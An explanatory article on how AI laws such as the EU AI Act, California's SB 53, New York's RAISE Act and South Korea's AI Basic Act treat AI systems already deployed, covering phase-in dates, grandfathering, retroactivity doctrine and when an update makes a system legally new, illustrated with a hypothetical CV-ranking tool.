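# Phased-in and retroactive safety obligations for AI systems already deployed

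## What does it mean to phase in a rule or apply it to existing systems?

Governments set safety rules for most products that can injure people, and they revise those rules as evidence of danger builds up. When the rules change, people already own and use many of these products. Lawmakers deal with this in transitional provisions, the clauses of a law that set when a new duty begins and whether it applies to products sold earlier. Companies were using AI to screen job applicants, assess borrowers and read medical scans well before legislators wrote rules specifically for AI. Legislators drafting the first broad AI statutes, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, therefore had to decide how to treat thousands of systems already in use.

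A transitional provision settles two matters that public debate tends to run together: when the duty starts, and which systems it covers.

A law can enter into force long before anyone has to comply with it. The date from which people must meet a duty is its application date. A phase-in is a schedule under which duties start, tighten or widen in steps. The AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) has seven milestones between February 2025 and August 2028, starting with bans on certain practices and ending with rules for AI inside regulated products. Legislators can also change the dates after a law is passed. The Act's heaviest requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the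 application date for the group that includes hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A rule's application date doesn't determine which systems it covers. Lawmakers can bind only the systems that companies first supply after that date, or they can also bind those already in use. They can make either choice whether the rule starts tomorrow or in five years.

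| | At once | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| New products only | From 1 January, builders must wire smoke alarms into every new house. Older houses need none. | New refrigerators must use less electricity from this year, and less again in three years. Nobody has to replace an old one. |
| Existing products too | From 1 January, a new property tax falls on every house, whenever the owner bought it. | Every block of flats must have sprinklers, the tallest blocks within two years and the rest within five. |

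### A CV-ranking tool

A hypothetical software company trains a model to score job applications against the job description and rank them. A recruiter then looks at the top twenty. The company first sells the tool to private employers in the EU in November 2027, a few weeks before the high-risk rules apply.

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the software company is the provider, the party that develops an AI system or model and supplies it. The employer is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its work. By selling the tool in November, the company has placed it on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business.

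Suppose a competitor launches a nearly identical product in January 2028. The competitor must meet the high-risk rules, but the first company is exempt, even for new copies it sells, as long as it leaves its tool's design essentially unchanged. Two employers who each buy a tool in February 2028 could therefore be ranking applicants under different legal requirements, and an applicant would have no obvious way of knowing which applied.

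If the EU had applied the rules to existing systems at once, the CV-ranking tool would have had to comply within weeks of its launch. If the EU had phased the rules in, the company might have had until, say, the end of 2029. Elsewhere in the Act, the EU did give providers of existing systems later deadlines, rather than the exemption the CV-ranking company received. Providers whose systems for generating text, images, audio or video were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output as artificial. Providers of older general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products, got two extra years, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' commentary *The AI Act*.

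### Exemptions, forward-looking duties and retroactivity

An exemption for existing systems, commonly called grandfathering, leaves products already on the market under the old requirements. The term comes from the late nineteenth century, when southern US states exempted men from new voting restrictions if their forefathers had been entitled to vote, which in practice meant white men. Modern uses are mostly mundane, such as New Orleans's 1972 ban on pushcart food vendors in the French Quarter, which exempted those who had traded there continuously for eight years or more. Some exemptions last indefinitely, others expire after a set time, and many end when the owner alters the product, for example by expanding an exempt power station.

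The alternative lawmakers most often consider is a forward-looking duty on existing systems, which requires a system built earlier to meet a new standard from a future date if it stays in use. Because the duty applies only to systems that stay in use, the owner can either upgrade the system or stop using it.

A retroactive duty in the strict sense is much harsher, because it attaches new legal consequences to conduct completed before the rule existed. Suppose a law passed in 2028 requires every CV-ranking tool in use to pass a bias test by 2030. This duty is forward-looking, and a company that sells one of these tools can run the test or take the tool off the market. If the law instead fined the company for having sold the tool in November 2027 without such a test, the company could no longer do anything to avoid the violation.

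The U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) is a standard statement of the distinction in American law. A worker had been harassed by a colleague, and while her case was under way Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which for the first time let victims in her position claim damages. The Court refused to apply the new remedy to the earlier events, partly because the employer had acted promptly once it learned of the harassment, which was enough to avoid liability under the law at the time. To decide whether a statute is retroactive, the Court asked whether it would impair rights a party held when it acted, increase liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions.

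A law does not meet that test just because it disappoints people's expectations. The Court's examples of ordinary forward-looking laws that have this effect include the property tax in the table, which may upset people who bought their houses before it existed, and a gambling ban that harms a developer with a half-built casino. The justices conceded that no test would classify every legal change cleanly.

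Even so, the casino developer has lost money on a past decision. Justice Antonin Scalia called this kind of effect "secondary" retroactivity in a concurring opinion in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*, a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court case. The US health department had tried to apply a formula for hospital costs to a period that was already over. Scalia thought the department could clearly have applied the formula to future costs, even if hospitals had signed long-term labour contracts in reliance on the old one. He compared this to taxing the future income of trusts that people had set up when such income was tax-free. The tax makes the trusts less attractive but doesn't change how income from earlier years is taxed. He cautioned, though, that a regulation that makes large past investments worthless may be unreasonable, and that a court may strike it down for that reason.

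Most of the AI rules that people call retroactive are like the tax on trusts. For example, since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a general summary of their training data for models released since January 2022. The law is not retroactive in the strict sense, because it requires developers to publish from 2026 onwards and does not penalise them for having published nothing in 2023. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, nevertheless writes that it applies "retroactively" to models that came out before its enactment. The summaries do describe data that companies have already used, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Landgraf* that reliance on earlier facts does not by itself make a law retroactive.

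The label "retroactive" still describes a real concern. The AI company xAI has sued California, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj observes that such a claim may be stronger where a company developed its secrets before it could foresee a duty to disclose them. This is a complaint about upset investment, Scalia's secondary kind of retroactivity, and deserves to be answered as one. Loring (2026) reports that on 5 March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend enforcement while the case continues, without deciding whether the statute is constitutional.

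A bill in the US Senate is an example of strict retroactivity for AI. It aims to treat AI systems as products, so that people can sue over a harmful one much as parents can sue the maker of a defective toy, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, states that the new liability would apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even if both the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. A company could therefore owe damages for a design choice it made before the statute existed, a fairness problem that lawyers writing in the National Law Review flagged soon after the bill appeared. The strongest objections to a provision like this have much less force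 against a deadline for upgrading old systems, so critics of "retroactive AI regulation" should be clear about which one they oppose.

### What can happen to a system already in use

Once a duty applies to an existing system, the provider can retrofit, withdraw or recall it. A retrofit changes a product already in use so that it meets a newer standard. For the CV-ranking tool, the provider might retrain the model on better data or keep a log of every ranking for auditors to examine. If a retrofit is impossible or too expensive, the provider can withdraw the tool by ending further supply, though employers who already have it keep it. In a recall, the provider gets existing copies back or disables them. Under the EU AI Act, switching a system off counts as a recall even if nobody returns it.

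How much of this is feasible depends on how the AI reaches its users.

Many systems are hosted, meaning the model runs on computers the provider controls and customers reach it through a website or a software connection. The provider can change a hosted system for all its customers at once, or shut it down.

Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. Anyone with a copy can change it, and the original developer cannot directly alter or delete it.

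Companies also often build models into other products, such as medical devices, cars or office software. The product's maker can update or replace the model if it has the necessary access to it and a way to reach the units already sold.

These arrangements overlap. The company behind the CV-ranking tool might run everything on its own servers, install an open-weight model on each employer's machines, or rent a general-purpose model from a large AI developer and build its ranking software around that. In the last case, the developer could change the model without the company asking for it.

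Legislators have begun to take account of this difference. When the European Union banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, it noted that a provider with continuing control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up reports of misuse. It also accepted that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and gave open-source release as an example. Fixing all existing systems by the same date would be fairly routine for a provider that still controls its system, but nearly impossible for one that has released its system openly.

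### The dispute over old systems

The argument for binding existing systems is that the people exposed to them need protection too. If the CV-ranking tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment for illness or childcare, the injury is the same whether the tool went on sale in November or January, and a rule limited to new products will leave those applicants waiting until employers happen to replace it. Exemptions can also reward whoever got to market first; the lawyers at Hogan Lovells call the EU's treatment of older high-risk systems a loophole and suspect it gives an unfair market advantage. The argument against is that companies obeyed the law as it was, invested on that basis and may face a costly redesign, and that their customers depend on the product. The EU justified its exemption by citing legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. Exemptions may also be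 politically necessary, because legislators may accept a strict rule for the future only if it spares what their constituents already own. *Landgraf* offers some evidence for this. A 1990 version of the civil rights bill expressly covered pending cases, and the president vetoed it; the 1991 version dropped that language and became law. The U.S. Supreme Court saw reason to think that the omission had helped, although the veto message had mentioned retroactivity only briefly. But the dropped clause was retroactive in the strict sense, and it is much less certain that lawmakers must make the same concession to pass a forward-looking duty, which gives owners years of notice and a chance to comply.

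## What do AI laws now require of systems already deployed?

The EU AI Act exempts some older AI systems and gives others a deadline to comply. Article 111 covers systems and models that companies supplied before the relevant rules began, and Article 113 sets the date each set of rules begins. The EU amended parts of both articles in July 2026, in the same law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Officials preparing the Act estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

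### The EU's timetable

The table follows the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. The amending law left two paragraphs of Article 111 unchanged, one on general-purpose models and one on large EU databases. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both alongside the new wording.

| Kind of AI | Rules begin | What happens to existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest bans | No exemption |
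| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | 2 August 2026 | Systems supplied before that date must comply by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Models supplied before that date must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
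| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030, changed or not |
| Components of large EU databases | As for other high-risk systems | Components supplied before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030 |

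For high-risk systems, "supplied" includes putting a system into service, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own staff counts as having supplied it from the day they start using it.

Both the 2024 text of the EU AI Act and the amended one give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, not 31 December 2030, as is sometimes reported. The European Commission's FAQ still gave the December date in late August 2026, a month after the amending law took effect, and a version online in April shows that the mistake predates the amendment. It probably comes from the neighbouring paragraph on EU databases, where 31 December 2030 is correct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists separate milestones for August and December 2030. A public authority that planned its procurement around the wrong date would be breaking the law for almost five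 months.

The databases hold records on borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation, and include the Schengen Information System. Legislators moved the cut-off for other high-risk systems but not for components of these databases. A component supplied in October 2027 would therefore miss the cut-off in the paragraph on databases. It would probably count as an ordinary high-risk system for public authorities and have to comply by August 2030, before the deadline for older components.

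The Act's requirements apply to AI in cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery mainly through separate laws for each sector. The rules for existing products will therefore depend on how the EU writes those laws.

### Bans and marking

The EU AI Act's bans apply regardless of when a system came onto the market, as the Commission's guidance confirms. Article 111 does not exempt older systems from them. An employer that had used software since 2019 to infer its employees' emotions on video calls had to stop by 2 February 2025, unless it had a medical or safety reason.

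The newest bans began on 2 December 2026. They cover sexual images of real people, realistic video and audio of that kind, and child sexual abuse material. Deployers may not use a system to make any of this material. Providers may not supply a system intended to produce it, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it.

The ban clearly covers deployers' use of old systems, because every use is a new act. It is harder to apply to providers, whose offence is placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A provider that did so in 2025 completed that act before the ban existed, so fining it for that launch would be retroactive in the strict sense. The safer reading is that a provider still offering an old system to new customers needs the safeguards now, but its obligations for copies it sold years ago are much less clear.

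Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. The Commission had proposed giving providers of existing systems six more months, until 2 February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*). In a presentation to national officials, the Commission argued that a technical measure is harder to add to an existing system and that providers would need time after a code of practice on marking was finished (Council of the EU, 2025, *Omnibus VII*). Legislators accepted the argument but allowed less time. They gave no extension for the Act's other transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot.

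The marking deadline passed days ago, and it is too soon to know how many providers met it. Compliance will be uneven in any case, because copies of an open-weight image generator downloaded in 2024 may keep producing unmarked pictures.

### Older general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, a company that brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to document how it built the model, give other firms the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

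Providers of models already on the market before that date must meet the same requirements by 2 August 2027. In practice, their advantage over providers of newer models is closer to one year than two, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. The Commission also promised that, until then, it would work with providers that had signed its code of practice and would not treat incomplete compliance as a breach of the code.

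Some of these duties are awkward to meet late. A developer that trained a model in 2022 may never have recorded where all its data came from, and may have copied works whose owners had reserved their rights. It can't repeat the collection properly, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this directly. Providers of older models need not retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, in three situations:

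- it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would impose a disproportionate burden.

A provider that relies on any of these forms of relief must disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and its training summary. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the draft contained only an acknowledgment that providers of older models would face challenges, and that the explicit relief was added later.

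The relief covers only training data that a provider can no longer trace or remove. The provider must still write the copyright policy and publish the summary, gaps included. The relief does not excuse the provider of a very powerful older model from testing or securing the model, which a company can do long after training ends. However, the guidelines do not define a disproportionate burden, and the provider is the first to judge its own case. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they carry weight because the Commission alone enforces these rules. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask for a model's recall.

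The August 2027 deadline may matter less for hosted models, because developers replace them quickly and many that were on sale in mid-2025 will probably be gone by then. Open-weight models stay in circulation longer. Their providers are exempt from some documentation duties if the licence is genuinely free and open and the model is not among the most powerful, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the training summary.

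### High-risk systems and the first-unit rule

Article 111 sets no deadline for high-risk systems outside the public sector. A provider whose system qualifies for the exemption need not put in place the risk management, data checks, logging and human oversight that the Act requires of a new competitor, unless it significantly changes the system's design. Lawyers still disagree about how large the change has to be. A provider that makes such a change must meet every relevant requirement, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system satisfies the rules.

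The exemption covers "operators", a term that in the Act includes deployers as well as providers. An employer using an exempt tool therefore does not have to meet the duties that the Act places on employers. These include telling job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them and, under Article 86, explaining the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone.

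The exemption for existing systems also covers some units sold after the cut-off. Under Recital 39, in the amending law's explanatory preamble, if a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit to the EU market before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Because one sale in the last week is enough, critics expect providers to rush products out before the deadline. There is also no limit on how long a provider can go on selling exempt units.

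This vocabulary comes from manufactured goods and fits software badly, because all the customers of a hosted tool may use the same copy on the provider's servers without receiving separate units. The natural way to apply it to a hosted tool is to say that the first customer's access fixes the date and later customers benefit from it. But recitals guide courts in interpreting a law and do not bind them as its articles do, so a judge could take a stricter view of a service that the provider alters every few weeks.

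### Which date is the cut-off?

Before the amendment, the cut-off for existing high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new wording exempts systems supplied before "the date of application of Chapter III", which contains the Act's high-risk rules, but Chapter III has no single date of application.

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the original Article 113, under which Section 4 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, covering the bodies that certify AI systems, took effect on 2 August 2025. The amendment did not change that date. Section 5, on standards and certificates, has no separate start date, so it took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems and impose the substantive duties, take effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

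The sensible reading is that the cut-off is the day Sections 1 to 3 begin to apply to the kind of system in question. Recital 39 supports this, since it describes the exemption as covering systems supplied before the "relevant provisions" apply and gives its purpose as providing sufficient time. A cut-off in August 2025 would have worked against that purpose by making the exemption narrower than it was before. In its presentation to the Council, the Commission also explained that no AI system legally counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, so it would be strange to sort high-risk systems into old and new by an earlier date. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise treats the cut-off for sensitive uses as moving to December 2027.

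The Commission's FAQ still gives 2 August 2026. That date looks outdated, much like the FAQ's wrong date for public authorities, but a company relying on the exemption for a product would want to confirm this.

If the later cut-off is right, the amendment both delayed the rules and permanently exempted more products from them. For hiring tools and other sensitive uses, the exemption now covers another sixteen months of new products. For AI in regulated products, legislators postponed the rules by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but the exemption cut-off moved by two years because the old text had set it at August 2026 for every high-risk system. Under that text, the maker of a diagnostic device launched in early 2027 would have had to bring it into line by August 2027. Under the later cut-off, the maker can sell the same device indefinitely without meeting the Act's requirements,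 as long as the design doesn't change. Because legislators tied the exemption to the date the rules start to apply, each postponement automatically extends it to more products.

### The CV-ranking tool under the amended Act

The tool is exempt on the sensible reading of the cut-off because it went on sale in November 2027, and the company can sign its five-hundredth customer in 2031 under the same exemption. On the FAQ's reading, the tool launched fifteen months too late to be exempt and must comply from 2 December 2027.

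A city council might also buy the tool. High-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030. A system's intended use is the purpose for which the provider supplies it, as shown in its instructions and marketing. If the provider advertises to local government, it has to upgrade the tool or leave that market by the deadline. If it sells to employers in general and one happens to be a council, it is less clear whether the deadline applies. A cautious provider would either upgrade the tool for everyone or sell the public sector a separate version.

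The company might also have built the tool on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. The tool's exemption does not cover the model. If the developer first supplied the model in the EU in March 2025, it had to bring the model into compliance by August 2027, three months before the ranking tool went on sale. An exempt system can therefore contain a model that must comply with the Act. The developer's documentation would help the CV company test for bias, but the Act would not require the company to do so.

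### Can authorities act against an exempt system that turns out to be dangerous?

Under Article 79 of the Act, national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police product safety, check an AI system against the Act's requirements when they have good reason to think it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system falls short, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than fifteen working days. Article 82 also lets authorities act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

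Neither Article 79 nor Article 82 fits an exempt system well. The system has no high-risk requirements to breach, so an Article 79 evaluation has little to measure it against, and Article 82 is written for compliant systems. Article 111 is a bigger obstacle because it says that "this Regulation" applies to operators of older high-risk systems only after a significant change, with an exception only for the bans. Taken literally, this means that Articles 79 and 82 do not apply before such a change.

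There is a reasonable argument against reading the exemption literally. Some high-risk systems also generate text, which their providers must mark by December 2026. Read literally, the exemption would end this duty a year later, when both it and the high-risk rules take effect. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant that, so the exemption may remove only the high-risk duties and leave the authorities' emergency powers in place. No court has ruled on this, because the exemption does not apply until December 2027. As the text stands, an authority that ordered the recall of an exempt CV-ranking tool under Article 79 would have a weak legal case.

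Other laws still apply. An employer that rejects applicants because of their sex or ethnicity breaks equality law whatever software it used, data protection law limits fully automated decisions, and medical devices have their own safety rules. However, an investigator may lack evidence. The amended Act lets equality bodies obtain, through the market surveillance authority, the documents that providers and deployers keep under the Act, but the Act does not require the provider of an exempt tool to create them. A rejected applicant who suspects that a tool penalises career gaps could complain to the right body and find that no one had to test for it.

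### California, New York and South Korea

American states have covered older models by attaching many of their laws' duties to the developer instead of the product. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, and legislators then reworked it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is broader and, like the EU's Act, singles out sensitive uses.

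| Law | Duties that a new product triggers | Duties that apply whatever the product's age |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a transparency report by the launch of a new frontier model or a substantially modified one | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. All frontier developers: report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
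| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a similar report at launch | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Check in advance whether a product counts as "high-impact" | Tell users about high-impact or generative AI, manage the risks of high-impact systems, and monitor the largest models throughout their life |

If a large California developer launched a frontier model in the autumn of 2025, it does not have to issue a transparency report for that model unless it releases a substantially modified version. But its safety framework has to cover the model from January 2026, and if the model is involved in a critical safety incident in 2027, the developer has to report it as it would for a new model. The developer does not have to retrain anything. The duties concern what the company does and discloses from now on, so they take little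 effort to apply to old models and are hard to challenge as retroactive.

They are also less demanding, and they cover fewer old models than the table implies. Few models released before 2025 used as many as 10²⁶ operations in training, so the threshold in effect exempts most of them. The EU's threshold for its strictest model rules is ten times lower and covers more of the older models.

South Korea's Act has no counterpart to the EU's exemption for existing high-risk systems. Its duties fall on businesses that offer high-impact AI, which includes systems that make significant judgements about individuals, such as hiring and loan decisions. On that wording, a company that launched a CV-ranking product in Seoul in 2023 and still sells it has had to manage its risks and arrange human oversight since January 2026, while its European equivalent may never have to. The Korean duty is easier to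 impose because breaking it has few consequences at first. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to hold off on fines for at least a year.

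## When does an update turn an old AI system into a new one?

Article 111 sets no end date for the exemption of private-sector high-risk systems, so it lasts until somebody changes the system significantly. Providers change software often. The CV-ranking tool would lose its exemption by January 2028 if a monthly bug fix counted as a significant change, but the company could sell the tool under the old rules for decades if only a complete rewrite counted.

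### The legal definition

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system is on the market or in use, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer makes the modification, the customer becomes the provider of the new system.

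Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, such as a ranking tool that adjusts itself according to which candidates recruiters invite to interview. These automatic changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and examined them in the conformity assessment. This condition may be hard to meet. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, point out that developers generally cannot anticipate how a deep-learning model will change before they see the new data. The researchers knew of no technique for reliably bounding the change and doubted that one would arrive soon. A provider could still limit the effects, for instance by halting the learning if error rates for any group of applicants move too far.

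Under the amended Article 111, as reproduced on euaiact.com, the exemption ends when systems undergo "significant changes in their designs". The article does not use the term "substantial modification", but *Recital 177*, on the European Commission's website, describes the two concepts as equivalent in substance. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte before the 2026 amendment, argues that the criteria are not fully identical because the exemption depends on the original design.

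The recital is the better authority, but the lawyers have a point. Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111 mentions only design. If the CV company started marketing its tool, unaltered, for deciding which employees to promote, only the purpose would change. The exemption would probably still end, because under Recital 128 a system with a new purpose is a new system, and the company would have supplied it after the cut-off.

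### Five changes to a hiring tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk hiring tool. The vendor had the tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes, taken together, likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

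The paper also describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether each is substantial. The table applies the definition to those four and to video analysis on its own.

| Change | Where the definition points | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear, leaning towards a new system | The tool still ranks applicants, but the assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
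| HR retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Same system, if the vendor planned for this | The data are of the same kind, though a marked loss of accuracy for one group could affect compliance |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Same system, within the range the vendor assessed | The vendor supplied these settings, so it should have foreseen their use |
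| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model | New system, unless the assessment covered the swap | Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, and the swap alters it significantly |
| The retailer adds video analysis | New system | The tool takes in a new kind of data and creates risks that nobody assessed |

Whether an updated system counts as new depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its initial assessment. CERRE observes that vendors can choose how broadly to define the assessment's scope, and a vendor that plans for many kinds of update will have to repeat the assessment less often.

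Several of these changes have different results for the exempt CV-ranking tool. Its provider sold it from the start for scoring any application against any job description, so an employer that extends it from shop assistants to managers has not changed its purpose. Adjusting the weights should also preserve the exemption, because the settings were part of the original design. Swapping the model poses the greatest risk to the exemption of the four smaller changes, and the provider may not have a choice. If it rents the model from a large developer that then retires it, the provider has to move to a successor or close the product. The definition covers a change to the system regardless of who makes it, so a supplier's decision could end an exemption that has no end date in law.

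A system can also behave differently without being modified itself. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm system sets looser thresholds for patients whom the first system rates as low-risk. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but also shifts its scores away from those the second vendor used to validate the alarm system. The alarm system may then work less well, though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

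### No assessment to compare with

Article 3(23) measures each change against the initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system never had. CERRE raises this problem for general-purpose systems, which lack an assessed purpose, but it is just as serious for exempt systems. On a literal reading, no change to an exempt tool counts as foreseen, so its provider could lose the exemption through routine retraining that a competitor with an assessed tool can carry out freely. Testing whether a change affects compliance is also odd when the system never had to meet the requirements.

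A more workable approach is to compare the updated system with the version on sale at the cut-off date and check whether the risk has grown. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules that the AI Act's concept draws on, offers some support. According to CERRE, the guide's criteria include whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. An authority can judge that without a conformity assessment, provided it knows how the old version behaved.

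SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to create that evidence before the cut-off by recording the tool's training methods, data categories, decision thresholds, business purposes and typical outputs. This is sensible advice, but the company writes the record itself and no outsider has to check it. A working copy of the old version would be better evidence, because an authority could run the same thousand CVs through both versions and compare the rankings.

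The EU has handled a similar problem for medical devices. When it replaced its device rules, officials published guidance on which changes would end an older device's transitional treatment, with a decision flowchart and examples of software changes that would and would not do so. Those devices had certificates under the earlier rules, however, so reviewers started from a baseline that exempt AI systems don't have.

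### The compute test for general-purpose models

The Commission uses a different test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes this when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

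Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold at which someone modifying it becomes a provider is a third of that, or 10²⁴. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes the model on job applications with 5 × 10²² operations, less than 2% of the original figure, does not become a provider. But developers often keep their training figures secret. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The same fine-tuning would then make the firm a provider. For the most powerful models, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

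The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall well short of the threshold, and says a company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* notes that the company must comply immediately, even if the original model came out before August 2025 and its developer has until August 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written shortly before the guidelines appeared, argued for extending the later deadline to every modified version of an older model. It called it "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak while the whole original model was still free of requirements, and added that a modifier cannot properly explain its changes to a model whose developer has not yet documented it. The high threshold largely answers the complaint about minor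 tweaks, but the few companies that cross it still face the documentation problem.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines shows that anything the developer builds on the same large training run counts as the same model, no matter how much computation it adds. A developer with a model from early 2025 could apparently keep training it without bringing forward its August 2027 deadline. This advantage lasts only until that date, when the developer must comply whether or not the model has changed.

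Several modifications in a row are harder to classify. If the recruitment firm used 6 × 10²³ operations in March and the same again in September, the two rounds together would pass the threshold of 10²⁴, though neither would alone. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds nothing in the guidelines on whether to add the rounds together, and advises companies to keep a running total. Below the threshold, responsibility for the modified model seems to stay with the original developer, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act does not require the modifier to tell the developer about its changes, so Orrick recommends that developers require this in their licences.

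### Internal use and small updates

Outsiders usually hear about an update because a company releases it, but a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own staff can alter it for years without releasing anything or anyone outside noticing. Even with a public product, it can be hard to say when a modification happens. Many companies test an update by sending a random share of users to the new version. CERRE notes that such a test might count as research on a future system or as use of a modified one, and the classification determines whether the company must reassess the system before the test or only before the full launch.

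*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in the powerful models that the most advanced developers use internally to write code and conduct research. These models have no customers who need a stable version. Staff can fine-tune them on company data, give them new tools, connect them to other models, or split one assessed model into several variants that develop separately.

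In Kwon and Casper's hypothetical, a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, but the company has treated each change as immaterial, so none has triggered a disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave room for this because they let a large developer set its own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", though it must explain them in its safety framework. Both laws require quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, which limits how long a change can go unreported, but the state receives summaries and not the underlying test results.

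The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that have signed it to reassess a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case. Kwon and Casper object that the company again decides what is material, and can judge each successive change too small to matter.

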